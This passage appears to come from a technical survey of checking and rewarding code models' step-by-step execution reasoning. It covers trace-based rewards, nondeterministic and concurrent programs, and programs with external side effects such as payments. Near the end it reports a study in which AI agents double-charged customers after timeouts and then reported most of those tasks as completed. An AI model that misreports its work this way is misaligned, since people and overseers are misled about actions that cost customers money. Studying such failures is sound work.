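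| Warm-up, then output rewards | 84.4 | 67.2 | 51.4 | 82.3 |
| Warm-up, then step and output rewards | 85.8 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 83.2 |

Output rewards raised accuracy on variables from 51.7% to 65.1%, presumably because predicting outputs better requires working out values better. But they raised next-line accuracy by less than a point, even though output accuracy rose by 17. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they share the same warm-up and pool of programs. Step rewards added 0.9 points to output accuracy and 21.6 points to next-line accuracy. The next-line gain took the model past its 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 68.7%.

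### Better tracing or practice with the question

The step-trained model was trained on probe questions of the same kind as REval's questions about variables and next lines, so it might have learned how to answer such questions without getting much better at following programs.

An experiment in the same paper supports this. Tang and colleagues trained two more versions that answered all the probe questions but earned rewards for only one type:

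| Probe questions that earned a reward | Variable | Next line |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | 75.7 | 54.6 |
| Next lines only | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Both | 74.5 | 73.0 |

Each reward mainly improved the type of answer it was for. The version rewarded only for values got more variables right than any other, but it was barely better at predicting the next line than the version trained on outputs alone (54.6% against 51.4%). This is surprising if the training taught the model to trace programs, since the values are usually enough to work out which branch runs. One possible reason is that next-line questions have their own conventions. For instance, at the end of a pass through a loop, the next line in the trace is the line that starts the loop, so a model that follows the loop correctly but names the first line inside it gets no credit.

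Step rewards raised the average of all seven scores from 76.3 to 80.8, but mostly through gains on the variable and next-line questions, which the models had practised. The average of the other five scores rose only from 83.1 to 83.6.

Tests of writing code are a better answer to the objection, because they contain no questions about steps. Tang and colleagues gave each version a second round of training, which rewarded it for writing programs that passed tests. The average over nine code-writing scores was 54.9 for the version that had started with the warm-up and output rewards, and 57.1 for the version that had started with the warm-up and step rewards. Seven of the nine scores rose. Familiarity with the probe questions can't explain this directly, so the step training probably taught the model something more general. But 2.2 points is a small gain, and the paper gives no spread across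 repeated training runs. (It also describes the gain over training with tests alone as up to 5.9 points. The two averages, 53.9 and 57.1, differ by 3.2 points, or 5.9%.)

The researchers illustrate the gain with a problem about counting substrings in which at least one character appears a minimum number of times. The output-trained model wrote code that required this of *every* character, while the step-trained model wrote the right condition. The researchers attribute the improvement to a better grasp of control flow. But the first model's mistake looks more like a misreading of the problem, and it isn't obvious how practice at tracing code would fix that.

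However, step rewards lowered accuracy on CRUXEval's input prediction task from 84.3% to 81.0%, a drop of about 26 of the 800 functions. This task requires working backwards from an output. It has no single trace to draw probe questions from, so the researchers rewarded only the final answer. The drop suggests that step rewards strengthened forward tracing while somewhat weakening backward reasoning, since a model that simply understood programs better should not have become less accurate on this task.

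### Giving each step its own credit

ExecVerify sums everything into one reward for the whole response, so a wrong step in a good response is reinforced along with the rest. Wang and colleagues instead assign credit to each step. Their model, StepCodeReasoner, predicts the output of each print statement in turn, and the algorithm calculates credit for each prediction at two levels.

The first level compares responses. The model writes five responses to the same problem, and the algorithm checks how many of them got a given step right. The second level looks at the rest of the same response and gives a right step more credit if later steps are right too. If r is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, the credit for the step is

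A = (r − mean of r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group) + 0.3 × r × (1 + share of later steps that are right).

Suppose a program has four prints and three of the five responses get the second one right. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.49. The second step then earns:

- 0.82 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.42 in a response where it is right and both later steps are right
- 0.82 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.12 in a response where it is right and both later steps are wrong
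- −1.22 in a response where it is wrong

The second level is based on the idea that a correct value helps the model get later values right, which isn't true for every program. In the paper's main example, a function has five lines that each process a different piece of the input, and none uses another's result. A model that gets the third value right and the fourth wrong still loses some credit for the third.

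The final answer earns its own reward, as large as that for all the steps together. In the case described earlier, where the model got three of six printed values wrong and still gave the right answer, the response earns 1.48 out of 2. Output-only training would have given it full marks. Wang and colleagues write that their approach effectively eliminates right answers through flawed reasoning, but a reward of 1.48 discourages such responses only mildly, and their results show that many remain. Here is the share of printed values and final answers that each model got right on CRUXEval's output prediction:

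| Model | Steps | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then output rewards | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then step and output rewards | 80.7% | 91.6% |

(Another table in the paper reports 88.0% final-answer accuracy for the output-trained model, which would halve its deficit on that measure.) The comparison is the most direct evidence that step rewards make the written steps more accurate. Yet almost a fifth of the steps were still wrong, and there were too few wrong final answers to account for all of them.

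Unlike ExecVerify's training, this training included no questions about which line runs next. Even so, next-line accuracy on REval was 63.1% with step rewards and 53.2% with output rewards alone, so some of the skill carried over to a new type of question. The model was also predicting the prints while it answered, which may have helped it track where it was in the execution.

It is less clear how much the model learned that it can use without the prints. When Wang and colleagues removed them from the test programs and asked directly for the final answer, StepCodeReasoner's average on CRUXEval fell from 91.1% to 84.8%. CodeReasoner, an earlier model of the same size trained with output rewards, scored 86.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, StepCodeReasoner scored 77.0% and CodeReasoner 77.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their model has internalised the skill of tracing.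 It did keep up with a strong model under unfamiliar conditions, but it lost its advantage. Much of the benefit seems to come from writing out the steps during the test, as with Nye and colleagues' scratchpad in 2021.

StepCodeReasoner averaged 64.8 on three code-writing benchmarks, and CodeReasoner averaged 62.6. Both were trained from the same 7B model, which averaged 63.4 beforehand, so output rewards slightly worsened its code writing and step rewards slightly improved it.

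### Choosing which accounts a model imitates

Researchers can also use traces before training to select the explanations a model learns from. Thakur and colleagues at IBM did this with the sliding-window check, then fine-tuned two models on the explanations that passed.

Their programs came from a language model too, and many were wrong. To choose among them, the researchers had the model write five solutions and 25 tests for each problem and ran every solution on every test. They grouped together the solutions that passed exactly the same tests and gave each group a score:

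score = number of solutions in the group × number of tests they all pass.

In the researchers' example, four solutions pass the same 18 tests, so their group scores 4 × 18 = 72. The fifth solution passes only five tests and scores 1 × 5 = 5. The researchers take the shortest, most readable program from the higher-scoring group.

The reasoning is that independent mistakes rarely agree. But the same model wrote all the solutions and tests, so they could share a misreading of the problem. On problems with known solutions, the chosen program was correct 96.9% of the time when its agreement score was above 60, but only 6.1% of the time when the score was below 15. With five solutions and 25 tests, the chosen program matched the known solution in 84.9% of 500 problems.

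To find out what each part of the method contributes, Thakur and colleagues trained the same 7B model on different kinds of data. The first two columns of scores are for predicting outputs, and HumanEval tests whether a model can write short functions:

| Training data | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 45.3 | 62.0 |
| Questions and answers without reasoning | 52.7 | 50.2 | 69.0 |
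| Model-written reasoning, picked by a model acting as judge | 59.3 | 54.1 | 75.5 |
| Reasoning from traces, one solution and one test per problem | 62.1 | 55.8 | 77.0 |
| Reasoning from traces, programs chosen by agreement | 68.2 | 59.7 | 81.5 |

In the 8.9-point gain from 59.3 to 68.2, the row in between shows that 2.8 points came from moving from judged reasoning to traces and 6.1 from choosing the programs by agreement. The split is similar for the other two tests, where roughly 70% to 75% of the gain came with better program selection. The paper concludes that grounding the reasoning in execution matters most, but it bases this on the full 8.9 points.

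None of these conditions removes only the step check. Testing its effect would require keeping the chosen programs and their traces but restoring the rejected accounts. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether discarding those accounts helped. The study is good evidence for the pipeline as a whole but weak evidence for the step check itself.

The large benefit of program selection is also a little puzzling, because an account of what a faulty program does can still be accurate. The most likely explanation is that each training example also includes a description of what the program is meant to do. If the program does something else, the model learns from a description and a trace that conflict.

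A second claim in the paper, that verifiability matters more than volume, has a similar problem. Thakur and colleagues infer this from Granite-3.3-8B, which scored 44.9% on LiveCodeBench after training on 25,000 accounts but 34.1% after training on the full 54,000. All 54,000 accounts had passed the same check, however, and the smaller set contained only problems that the model had failed before training, so the comparison is about difficulty. For the other model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, the two sets gave nearly the same result.

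The researchers also examined the trained Qwen model's reasoning and found far more specific values and variable names than before training. They did not run this reasoning through their trace check, which would have shown whether the added detail was correct.

### Correct steps in the wrong form

Jung and colleagues had a language model rewrite execution traces as ordinary reasoning, but did not check the results against the traces. For comparison, they had the same model reason through the programs without seeing a trace and told it whether its output was right. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then looked for mistakes in 200 samples and judged the intermediate steps correct in 91.5% of the accounts based on traces and 73.0% of those written without them.

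They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on each kind of data and tested it on seven sets of problems in mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Raw traces | 36.4 |
| Reasoning with feedback on the output | 56.9 |
| Traces rewritten as reasoning | 58.5 |

Making the steps much more accurate brought a gain of 1.6 points. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the gain was 3.7 points, most of it from a single coding test.

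Training a model on correct steps can still make it worse at other tasks. Every step in the raw execution traces was correct, but after training on them, the 4B model's score on one mathematics test fell from 59.5 to 3.1. Jung and colleagues attribute the drop to the traces' format, which is nothing like the prose a model needs for solving other problems.

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* also turned traces into prose, on a far larger scale, with about 80 million accounts of general Python functions. It discarded an account only if the final output was wrong, so an account with a faulty step and the right output could stay in. Adding these accounts to the fine-tuning data still raised Qwen2.5-7B's output prediction score on CRUXEval from 48.5% to 75.5%.

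They then trained models further with rewards for outputs alone. On contest programs, the 7B model reached 79.7% if it had started with the accounts and 75.7% if it had not. For a 3B model, the figures were 66.4% and 57.1%. Starting with the accounts helped, especially for the smaller model, but both models also improved a lot with output rewards alone. The study did not require a check of each step, so, as with the IBM study, it remains unclear whether one would have added anything.

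### Whether the skill carries over to other work

Most of the large gains so far are on tests that ask what a program does. Zhang and colleagues offer a comparison on tasks further from the training. They trained Qwen3-8B on word problems built from contest programs, using either a reward for the right answer or one based on how many of the program's intermediate results the solution reached. The averages were:

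| Reward | General reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.2 | 66.7 | 44.6 |
| Final answer | 63.8 | 69.4 | 48.0 |
| Intermediate results | 65.2 | 70.5 | 47.5 |

Rewarding final answers produced most of the improvement. Also rewarding intermediate results added 1.4 points in general reasoning and 1.1 in mathematics, but lowered the code score by half a point. Nearly all of the added gain in general reasoning comes from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from the researchers' own test, which resembles the training problems. Taken together, scores on the other four tests barely changed. The gains may be limited partly because this reward favours solutions that follow the program's method, even though word problems often have other good solutions.

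The evidence on practical software work comes from the Code World Model, which Meta's FAIR CodeGen team describes in *CWM* (2025). The team built it on the premise that a model has to learn what code does when it runs, and that this should help it write code. They recorded runs of more than 120 million Python functions and trained the model to predict the local variables after each line.

Training on execution traces makes models much better at predicting outputs. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on CRUXEval's output prediction. It scored 37.8% without extra training, 49.3% after fine-tuning on outputs and 73.5% after fine-tuning on traces. The trace-trained model worked through about 39 instructions per function before it answered, so part of its advantage comes from writing out the steps. Chen and colleagues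 report in the introduction to their checkpoint benchmark that adding Python traces to the training of an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's model raised its score on the same test from 44.6% to 73.9%.

The same change made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real projects. The model scored 18.6% without the traces and 18.4% with them, a difference of one problem. A model can therefore become far better at predicting how programs run without becoming noticeably better at repairing software.

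Training on traces could plausibly make a model better at predicting execution without raising its SWE-bench score. A system working on SWE-bench can usually run the code, so it has less need to predict what the code will do. It also has to find the right file and understand what users are complaining about, and training on traces of single functions teaches neither. Meta's traces also leave out global variables and side effects, which bugs in large projects often depend on. The SWE-bench result doesn't rule out a small benefit, however, because with 500 problems, chance alone can easily shift a score by two points, about the size of the gain in code writing that Tang and colleagues found.

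Predicting how a program will run helps more directly if the model uses its predictions while it works. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, a model writes a solution to a contest problem, predicts its output on the sample tests and revises the program if the prediction looks wrong. A version of Meta's model trained to do this solved 63.2% of the problems in one collection and 62.3% in another. A version trained only to solve problems, with one attempt at each, solved 60.8% and 61.0%. When the researchers ran the sample tests instead of having the model predict the results, the scores rose to 65.3% and 63.8%.

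## Programs whose runs differ on the same input

The function find_peak runs the same way whenever it gets the same list, and nearly all the programs in the benchmarks above also repeat their runs when given the same input. A *nondeterministic program* can run differently on the same input. A trace of such a program shows only one possible run, so a claim that contradicts the trace may be true of the next run.

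### Where the differences come from

Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, in *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, separate values that a program gets from its environment, such as the time, from the order in which its parts happen to run. Six sources account for most of the variation in practice. Each can change the output in one program and only the path in another:

| Source | The output changes if the program… | Only the path changes if the program… |
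|---|---|---|
| Thread scheduling | has two threads add their names to one list | has two threads each fill their own slot in a list |
| Random numbers | rolls a die | sorts a list by comparing numbers in a random order |
| Clocks | prints the time | reloads a file after a minute, and the file is unchanged |
| Iteration order | prints the words in a set one by one | counts the letters in those words |
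| Memory addresses | prints an object that has no printed form of its own | uses addresses only to find objects in a table |
| Order of floating-point sums | prints the exact total | rounds the total to two decimals |

(A thread is a part of a program that can run alongside the others. The operating system's scheduler determines which thread runs at each moment.)

Iteration order varies because Python picks a new random number each time it starts and uses it to decide where strings go in a set. A loop over the same words can therefore visit them in a different order in the next run. Sums vary because computers store most decimal numbers only approximately. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If threads deliver the three numbers in whatever order they finish, a test for whether the sum is greater than 0.6 can pass in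 some runs and fail in others.

A difference between runs may not reach the output, because later steps such as rounding, sorting or counting can hide it, just as they can hide a wrong value.

### A sorting function with two threads

Thakur and colleagues include a nondeterministic program among their own examples, the function that splits a list into chunks and sorts them. Its name is parallel_sort, and it does the following:

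1. Split the list into chunks.
2. Create a list named sorted_chunks with one empty slot (`None`) per thread.
3. For each slot, start a thread that sorts one chunk, stores it in the slot and prints a message.
4. Wait until every thread has finished.
5. Join the chunks, sort the result and return it.

Thakur and colleagues recorded it sorting [-2, 3, -1, 0] with two threads. Right after the main program started the first thread, the trace shows that thread as "stopped" and sorted_chunks as `[[-2, 3], None]`. So the first thread had already finished by the time the main program reached its next line. Nothing in the program requires that. If the scheduler had let the main program continue first, both slots would still have been empty:

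| Point in the main program | sorted_chunks in the recorded run | Other possible contents |
|---|---|---|
| After starting the first thread | `[[-2, 3], None]` | `[None, None]` |
| After starting the second thread | `[[-2, 3], [-1, 0]]` | `[None, None]`, `[[-2, 3], None]` or `[None, [-1, 0]]` |
| After waiting for both | `[[-2, 3], [-1, 0]]` | none |

The function returns [-2, -1, 0, 3] under every schedule. (It loses numbers on some other inputs, but the schedule doesn't cause that.) A final-output check is therefore stable if it compares the returned list. If it compared the printed text, it could fail too, because either thread may print its message first.

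Suppose a model writes that sorted_chunks is still `[None, None]` when the main program starts its second thread. That describes a valid run, but a step check against this trace would reject it. Accepting a false account is probably worse. An account could say that starting a thread makes the main program wait until the thread has finished. This is false but agrees with all the recorded values, and a model trained on such accounts could learn a wrong rule about threads. The account that Thakur and colleagues print avoids both problems, since it gives the contents of the slots without saying when the threads filled them.

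Recording can also affect which schedule occurs. Musuvathi and colleagues note that small changes, such as adding debugging statements, can make a faulty order of events far less likely. A tracer similarly slows the program it records, so recorded runs may not be typical of unrecorded ones.

### Claims about this run, some run and every run

"The first slot fills up before the second thread starts" could mean that it did in the recorded run, that it can, or that it always does. Each reading needs different evidence:

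| Claim | Example for parallel_sort | What confirms it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This run | the first slot was full before the second thread started | the trace of this run | the trace of this run |
| Some run | both slots can be empty at that point | one run in which they are | a proof that no run allows it |
| Every run | both slots are full when the joining starts | a proof, or a check of every possible run | one run in which they aren't |

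A single trace is enough to check claims about its own run. It can also show that something is possible, or disprove a claim that something always happens, but it cannot prove such a claim. Explanations of programs make many claims of this kind. For example, "the function then joins the two sorted chunks" describes what the function does in general, even if the writer was looking at only one trace.

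Repeating a run gives only limited assurance. If a claim holds in 100 independent runs, we can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 3% of runs, because a claim with a 3% failure rate would fail at least once in 100 runs about 95% of the time. This bound applies only to runs under the same conditions. Musuvathi and colleagues describe a test at Microsoft that was part of a nightly batch in which each test ran hundreds to millions of times. It had passed for many months before it got stuck one night.

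Sometimes the program text is enough to show that a claim holds in every run. In parallel_sort, each thread fills its slot before it finishes, and the main program waits for both threads before it joins the chunks. So both slots must be full by the time it joins them, whatever the scheduler does. A tester who can choose the questions could ask about sorted_chunks only after the wait, when its value is the same in every run on this input.

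### Predicting the next event in Go programs

*When the Next Step Is Not One Step* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) measures how much runs differ and tests whether a model can learn to predict the differences. The programs are in Go, where programmers split work among lightweight threads called goroutines. Go's tracing tool records when a goroutine is created, starts running, gives way to another, blocks (has to wait), is unblocked or ends.

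The study cuts each recorded run at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. At each cut, the model gets the program, up to ten of the most recent events and the status of every goroutine, and must predict which of the six kinds of event comes next. The test programs are 54 small reproductions of real bugs in systems such as Kubernetes and CockroachDB. Each ran about five times, which gave 798 events to predict from 162 different prompts.

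A model that gives one answer per prompt can get at most 58.9% of these right, which is the score from picking the most frequent event for every prompt after seeing the results. For example, if the five runs behind a prompt continue with start, start, start, block and create, the best single answer is "start", which is right three times out of five. A benchmark that graded against one trace per program would have counted the other 41.1% as the model's mistakes.

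Hapuarachchi ran 166 programs 100 times each to see how well five runs represent a program, and compared the next events at each cut. There were enough usable runs for 444 combinations of program and cut, and the next event varied between runs in all of them.

The comparison uses *total-variation distance*, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(e) − q(e)|,

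where the sum runs over the kinds of event e. For example:

| | Start | Block | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in 100 runs | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share in 5 runs | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. We would have to move a fifth of the probability from one event to another to make the two rows match. The distance is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows with no event in common.

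Estimates from five runs differed from the reference of about 100 runs by 0.24 on average. The difference fell to 0.11 with 20 runs and 0.05 with 50. The five-run estimates also had the wrong event as the most common in about a third of the draws, and they tended to miss rare events. The figure for 50 runs is too low because those runs are half of the reference they are compared with. Two separate halves of the reference differed by 0.11.

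Some of the measured variation comes from the method. Runs of the same program differ in length, so the halfway point of one run may be a few events later than that of another. The 58.9% and the zero out of 444 therefore overstate how often exactly the same history leads to different next events. But a program whose runs differ in length or event order is already nondeterministic, so these programs almost certainly vary a great deal.

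Hapuarachchi then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in two ways. One version learned from each observed event as if it were the right answer. In the other, training also pushed the model's probabilities towards the shares observed in the five runs. The results were disappointing:

| Predictor | Correct next events |
|---|---|
| Always "start" | 35.5% |
| Untrained model | 32.3% |
| Trained on single events | 36.3% |
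| Trained on five-run shares as well | 33.6% |

The differences between the trained models and the constant answer are within sampling error. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much stronger general model, did no better without training, at about 35%. Hapuarachchi claimed in an earlier version of the paper that the trained model beat Gemini, but withdrew the claim after adding the constant answer as a comparison.

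Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model can score well by naming the most common event. On total-variation distance from the five-run shares, where lower is better, the model trained on single events scored 0.40, the model trained on shares scored 0.42, and a simple rule based on the last event scored 0.44. Even a perfect model would score about 0.24, because shares from only five runs differ from the true probabilities by about that much. The trained models did slightly better than the rule, so they learned something, but training on shares gave no advantage over training on single events.

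The study is too small to show that the approach can't work. It had 63 training programs, and the model memorised its training examples after one pass through them. Hapuarachchi also trained each version only once. The shares calculated from five runs were noisy, which is probably part of the problem, and Hapuarachchi recommends at least 20 runs for future work.

If a goroutine waits for a message that no other goroutine can ever send, it will never resume. Hapuarachchi derives this pattern from how Go's scheduler works, and predicting it needed no training. All five runs of such programs agreed, but the derivation covers every run, which five recordings alone could not.

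### Leaving such programs out, or fixing what varies

The easiest remedy is to use only programs that always run the same way. Chen and colleagues had retained 320 hard contest programs for their checkpoint benchmark, then removed two after a final audit found that their output varied. They had to remove so few because contest programs rarely use threads or random numbers. Applying the same rule to server software would exclude much of what people want to check. Repeated runs can also miss rare variation. A program that behaves differently once in 100 runs will look the same in three runs about 97% of the time.

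Many programs need only a small change to become repeatable. Random-number generators compute their numbers from a starting value, the seed, so a program that always uses the same seed gets the same numbers. Musuvathi and colleagues reset the seed to a constant before each test run. They didn't control the clock, because most programs they saw read the time but didn't use it to choose a branch. Python also has a setting that fixes the random number that affects the order of items in a set.

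Even with a fixed seed, a model that sees only the code can't be expected to predict that a die roll in the trace will be a 4. For the step check to be fair, the tester has to include the random numbers in the question or ask only about steps that don't depend on them. The check still covers only one run, so a claim that holds for seed 1 may fail for seed 2.

### Recording a run so that it can happen again

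With record and replay, the program runs once while a tool logs everything that could differ next time. To repeat the run, the tool feeds the logged values back to the program. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* how their tool, rr, does this for ordinary Linux programs.

It relies on the fact that processors are mostly deterministic. Given the same memory contents and the same instructions, a processor nearly always does the same thing, so rr has to log only what enters from outside:

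- **Requests to the operating system.** When a program reads a file, the clock or a network message, rr logs what came back. During replay, the program doesn't open the file or contact the network again but receives the logged result.
- **Switches between threads.** The tool runs one thread at a time and logs when it switches. To find the same moment during replay, it uses the processor's count of conditional branches, together with the values in the processor's registers (its small internal storage).
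- **Unusual instructions.** A few instructions read a timer or produce random numbers directly. The tool intercepts these or replaces them.

Replay also preserves memory layout, so addresses stay the same. The order of a Python set should stay the same too, since Python gets the random number for its sets from the operating system.

A tester can record a run with little logging and add a detailed tracer during the replay, when the tracer can no longer change the schedule. *OmniLink* (2026), which checks traces of concurrent systems against a specification, uses rr this way. When a trace violates the specification, *OmniLink* replays the run, stops at the operation in question and inspects values that the original trace didn't include. A step checker could do the same for a claim about a variable that nobody had logged.

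In four of O'Callahan and colleagues' five tests, recording made the program take between 1.5 and 1.8 times as long. The fifth test was a software build that normally uses several processor cores. Recording made it take 7.85 times as long, and replay took 11.93 times as long. Restricting the build to one core without recording made it take 3.36 times as long, so running one thread at a time accounts for a good part of the slowdown.

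Because rr runs only one thread at a time, it can't reproduce bugs that depend on two threads briefly seeing changes to memory in different orders, as can happen on a real multicore processor. Other bugs appear only with a particular timing that recording disturbs. O'Callahan and colleagues added a "chaos mode" that makes scheduling more random, and it reproduced many more of these bugs.

*Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) proposes logging only the messages between threads and the order in which the threads run. This avoids rr's large logs, but a replay could still take a different path if, for example, the program branches on the current time.

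Whatever the tool logs, replay only reproduces a single run. It is the right way to check an account of that run, but it does not show how other runs might differ. Replaying parallel_sort a thousand times would show the first slot full every time.

### Accepting any permitted order

A checker can instead accept every order of events that the program allows. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, gives the standard definition of which orders are fixed. Event a *happened before* event b if

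- both belong to the same process and a came first, or
- a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b.

If neither event happened before the other, the definition leaves their order open. For threads, starting a thread works like sending it a message, and so does finishing while another thread waits. In parallel_sort this gives the chain:

create the slots → start the first thread → the first thread fills its slot → the wait ends → join the chunks

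The main program starts the second thread after starting the first and before the wait ends, but no chain connects this event to the filling of the first slot. So a checker should accept a claim that puts these two events in either order. It should reject a claim that the main program joins the chunks before the first slot is full, because that contradicts the chain.

Musuvathi and colleagues use the same relation to avoid repeating work. Their tool represents each run as a graph of events and the required orders between them, and treats two runs with the same graph as equivalent even if they ran at different speeds.

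However, a graph of one run can contain orders that hold only in that run. The threads in parallel_sort use a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time, to keep their printed messages apart. If the first thread takes the lock first, the graph shows its message before the second thread's, but the order may be reversed in the next run. A checker that treated every recorded order as required would reject true claims about the messages, so it has to distinguish the orders that the program forces from those that happened to occur.

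The checker also needs the values that the variables would have held in the other order. These are easy to work out for parallel_sort, where each thread works on its own chunk. If one thread branches on a value that another changes, a different order can run statements that never ran in the recording, and rearranging the recorded events will not produce them. The recorder must also log the starts, waits, locks and messages of all threads. Thakur and colleagues' trace of parallel_sort follows only the main program.

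Accepting more runs as correct also lets more errors through. Ibias and Núñez (2023), in *Squeeziness for non-deterministic systems*, describe this problem for outputs: if a correct system may answer an input in several ways, a fault can lead to one of the other permitted answers, and the test passes. They adapt an entropy measure of lost information to such systems. In simulations, the new measure's correlation with the rate of hidden faults was above 0.9 for more than 88% of the systems. Checking traces probably has the same weakness, since a faulty run can look like a permitted run that took another course.

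### Trying many schedules

To test an "every run" claim, one can write it as an assertion and run the program under many schedules. Musuvathi and colleagues built Chess, a tool that controls the scheduling so that each run follows a different order. On the Microsoft test that got stuck after months of passing, Chess found the cause in just over 20 seconds, after trying 6,737 schedules. It also saved the faulty schedule, so the developers could repeat it at will.

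Trying all schedules is rarely possible. Two threads with m steps each can interleave in (2m)!/(m!)² ways, which is 184,756 for 10 steps each and about 138 billion for 20. Chess therefore starts with schedules that rarely interrupt a thread while it could still continue. With at most c interruptions in a run of k steps, the number of schedules grows roughly like kᶜ instead of exponentially, and Musuvathi and colleagues found that two interruptions were enough to reproduce serious bugs. To save more time, Chess doesn't interrupt threads inside libraries that its users trust. If it finds no violation, the claim held on the schedules it tried, but a violation that needs more interruptions could remain.

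Making the program smaller also limits the number of schedules. *CONCUR* (2026) tests AI-written concurrent Java programs on 115 problems with a model checker, a tool that explores the states a program can reach. To keep this feasible, the problem descriptions limit the number of threads and repetitions. A program that passes with a few threads might still fail with more.

Random schedules can come with a guarantee. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, give each thread a random priority and always run the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting. At d − 1 random steps, they lower the priority of the running thread. Here d is the depth of the bug, the smallest number of "this before that" conditions that will trigger it. For a program with n threads and k steps, each run finds a bug of depth d with a probability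 of at least

1 / (n × kᵈ⁻¹).

A tester can treat a schedule that violates an "every run" claim like such a bug. For example, it is false that the first slot of parallel_sort is always full when the second thread starts. Violating this claim requires only that the main program start the second thread before the first one fills its slot, so d = 1. With three threads, counting the main program, each run has at least a 1/3 chance of exposing the violation, and the chance of missing it in 20 runs is at most (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. If a violation needs two conditions in a program with three threads and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed chance drops to 1 in 3,000 per run, and a tester would need about 9,000 runs to be 95% sure of finding it.

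These guarantees cover the worst case, and Burckhardt and colleagues often found bugs much faster. But nobody knows the depth of a violation before finding it. Even if 9,000 runs find no violation, one that needs three conditions may still exist. The method also varies only the schedule, so the tester has to supply the inputs.

### Comparing frequencies

Some claims are about how often something happens, such as "the first thread usually finishes before the second starts". A replay cannot check these claims because it repeats a single run, and neither can a search through schedules, because it favours orders that are rare in normal use. The tester has to run the program many times under normal conditions and compare how often the event occurs with the claim.

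Hapuarachchi's figures give an idea of how many runs are needed. After twenty runs, the average distance was still 0.11, which is close enough to tell "usually" from "hardly ever" but not 60% from 50%. The shares also depend on the machine, how busy it is and the version of the language. A first thread that finishes early in 95 of 100 runs on an idle laptop may do so much less often on a busy server, even with the same program and input.

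## Programs that act on the outside world

A program that sorts a list keeps the result in its own memory, where a tracer can read it. A program that deletes a file, updates a database or sends a payment changes something outside its memory, and may get back only a short code meaning "success". A trace of the program's variables records that code but not the change itself, because the file, the database and the payment aren't variables of the program.

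### A payment charged twice

This invented function charges a customer and tries again if the payment service takes too long to answer:

```python
def pay(customer, amount):
    attempts = 0
    status = "new"
    while status != "ok":
        attempts = attempts + 1
        try:
            status = send_charge(customer, amount)
        except TimeoutError:
            status = "timeout"
    return status
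```

Suppose `pay("Ana", 40)` times out on the first attempt and succeeds on the second. A timeout means only that no answer came in time. The request may have got lost, the service may have charged the card before its answer got lost, or the request may still be on its way. The variables are the same in all three cases, but the service's ledger, its record of completed charges, differs:

| Moment | attempts | status | Charges if the request got lost | Charges if the answer got lost | Charges if the request is delayed |
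|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt has timed out | 1 | "timeout" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second attempt has succeeded | 2 | "ok" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ten minutes later | – | – | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ana pays 40 in the first case and 80 in the other two. The function returns "ok" every time, so a final-output check passes, and so does a step check on every variable and branch. An account of the run can still contain claims that the trace doesn't settle:

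| Claim | What settles it |
|---|---|
| "The function tried twice" | the trace |
| "The first attempt timed out" | the trace |
| "The first attempt didn't charge the card" | the ledger |
| "Ana paid 40 in total" | the ledger |
| "It was safe to try again" | the service's rules for repeated requests |

Even a correct ledger doesn't confirm the last claim. If the first request got lost, it was only by luck that Ana paid once, because the function would have done the same in the other two cases.

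Some services let a program repeat a request safely by attaching an *idempotency key*, a label that the program reuses if it has to send the request again. According to *Idempotent requests*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, the program can then retry after a connection error without performing the operation twice. If both of Ana's requests carried the same key and the service follows its rules, a checker could conclude from the requests and those rules that she paid once.

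### How AI agents handle timeouts

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how often language models make this mistake when they work as agents, carrying out tasks by calling tools. Li built a sandbox of six simulated services for jobs such as charging customers and sending email. The sandbox made some requests time out and carried out others twice. Li graded 25,930 runs against a ledger of every completed action.

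When the response to a request was lost, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether the first attempt had worked. When the request was delayed, this check found nothing, and they created duplicates in 56% of runs.

Li proves that more careful checking cannot rule out duplicates without idempotency keys or a known limit on how late a request can arrive. Suppose an agent must complete a payment even if the first request never arrives. It has to resend at some point, say after five minutes. If the first request is only ten minutes late, the agent sees the same thing during those five minutes, so it still resends, and both requests go through. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate.

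The agents' own reports were a poor substitute for checking the ledger. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs contained a duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed.

To separate safe retries from lucky ones, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, had models choose what to do after a timeout and then replayed each choice in the three cases above. In one test, the prompt gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key but also displayed an invalid one labelled "Candidate recovery key". The model made 40 choices:

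- In 10, it retried with the valid key, which worked in all three cases and gave 30 correct end states.
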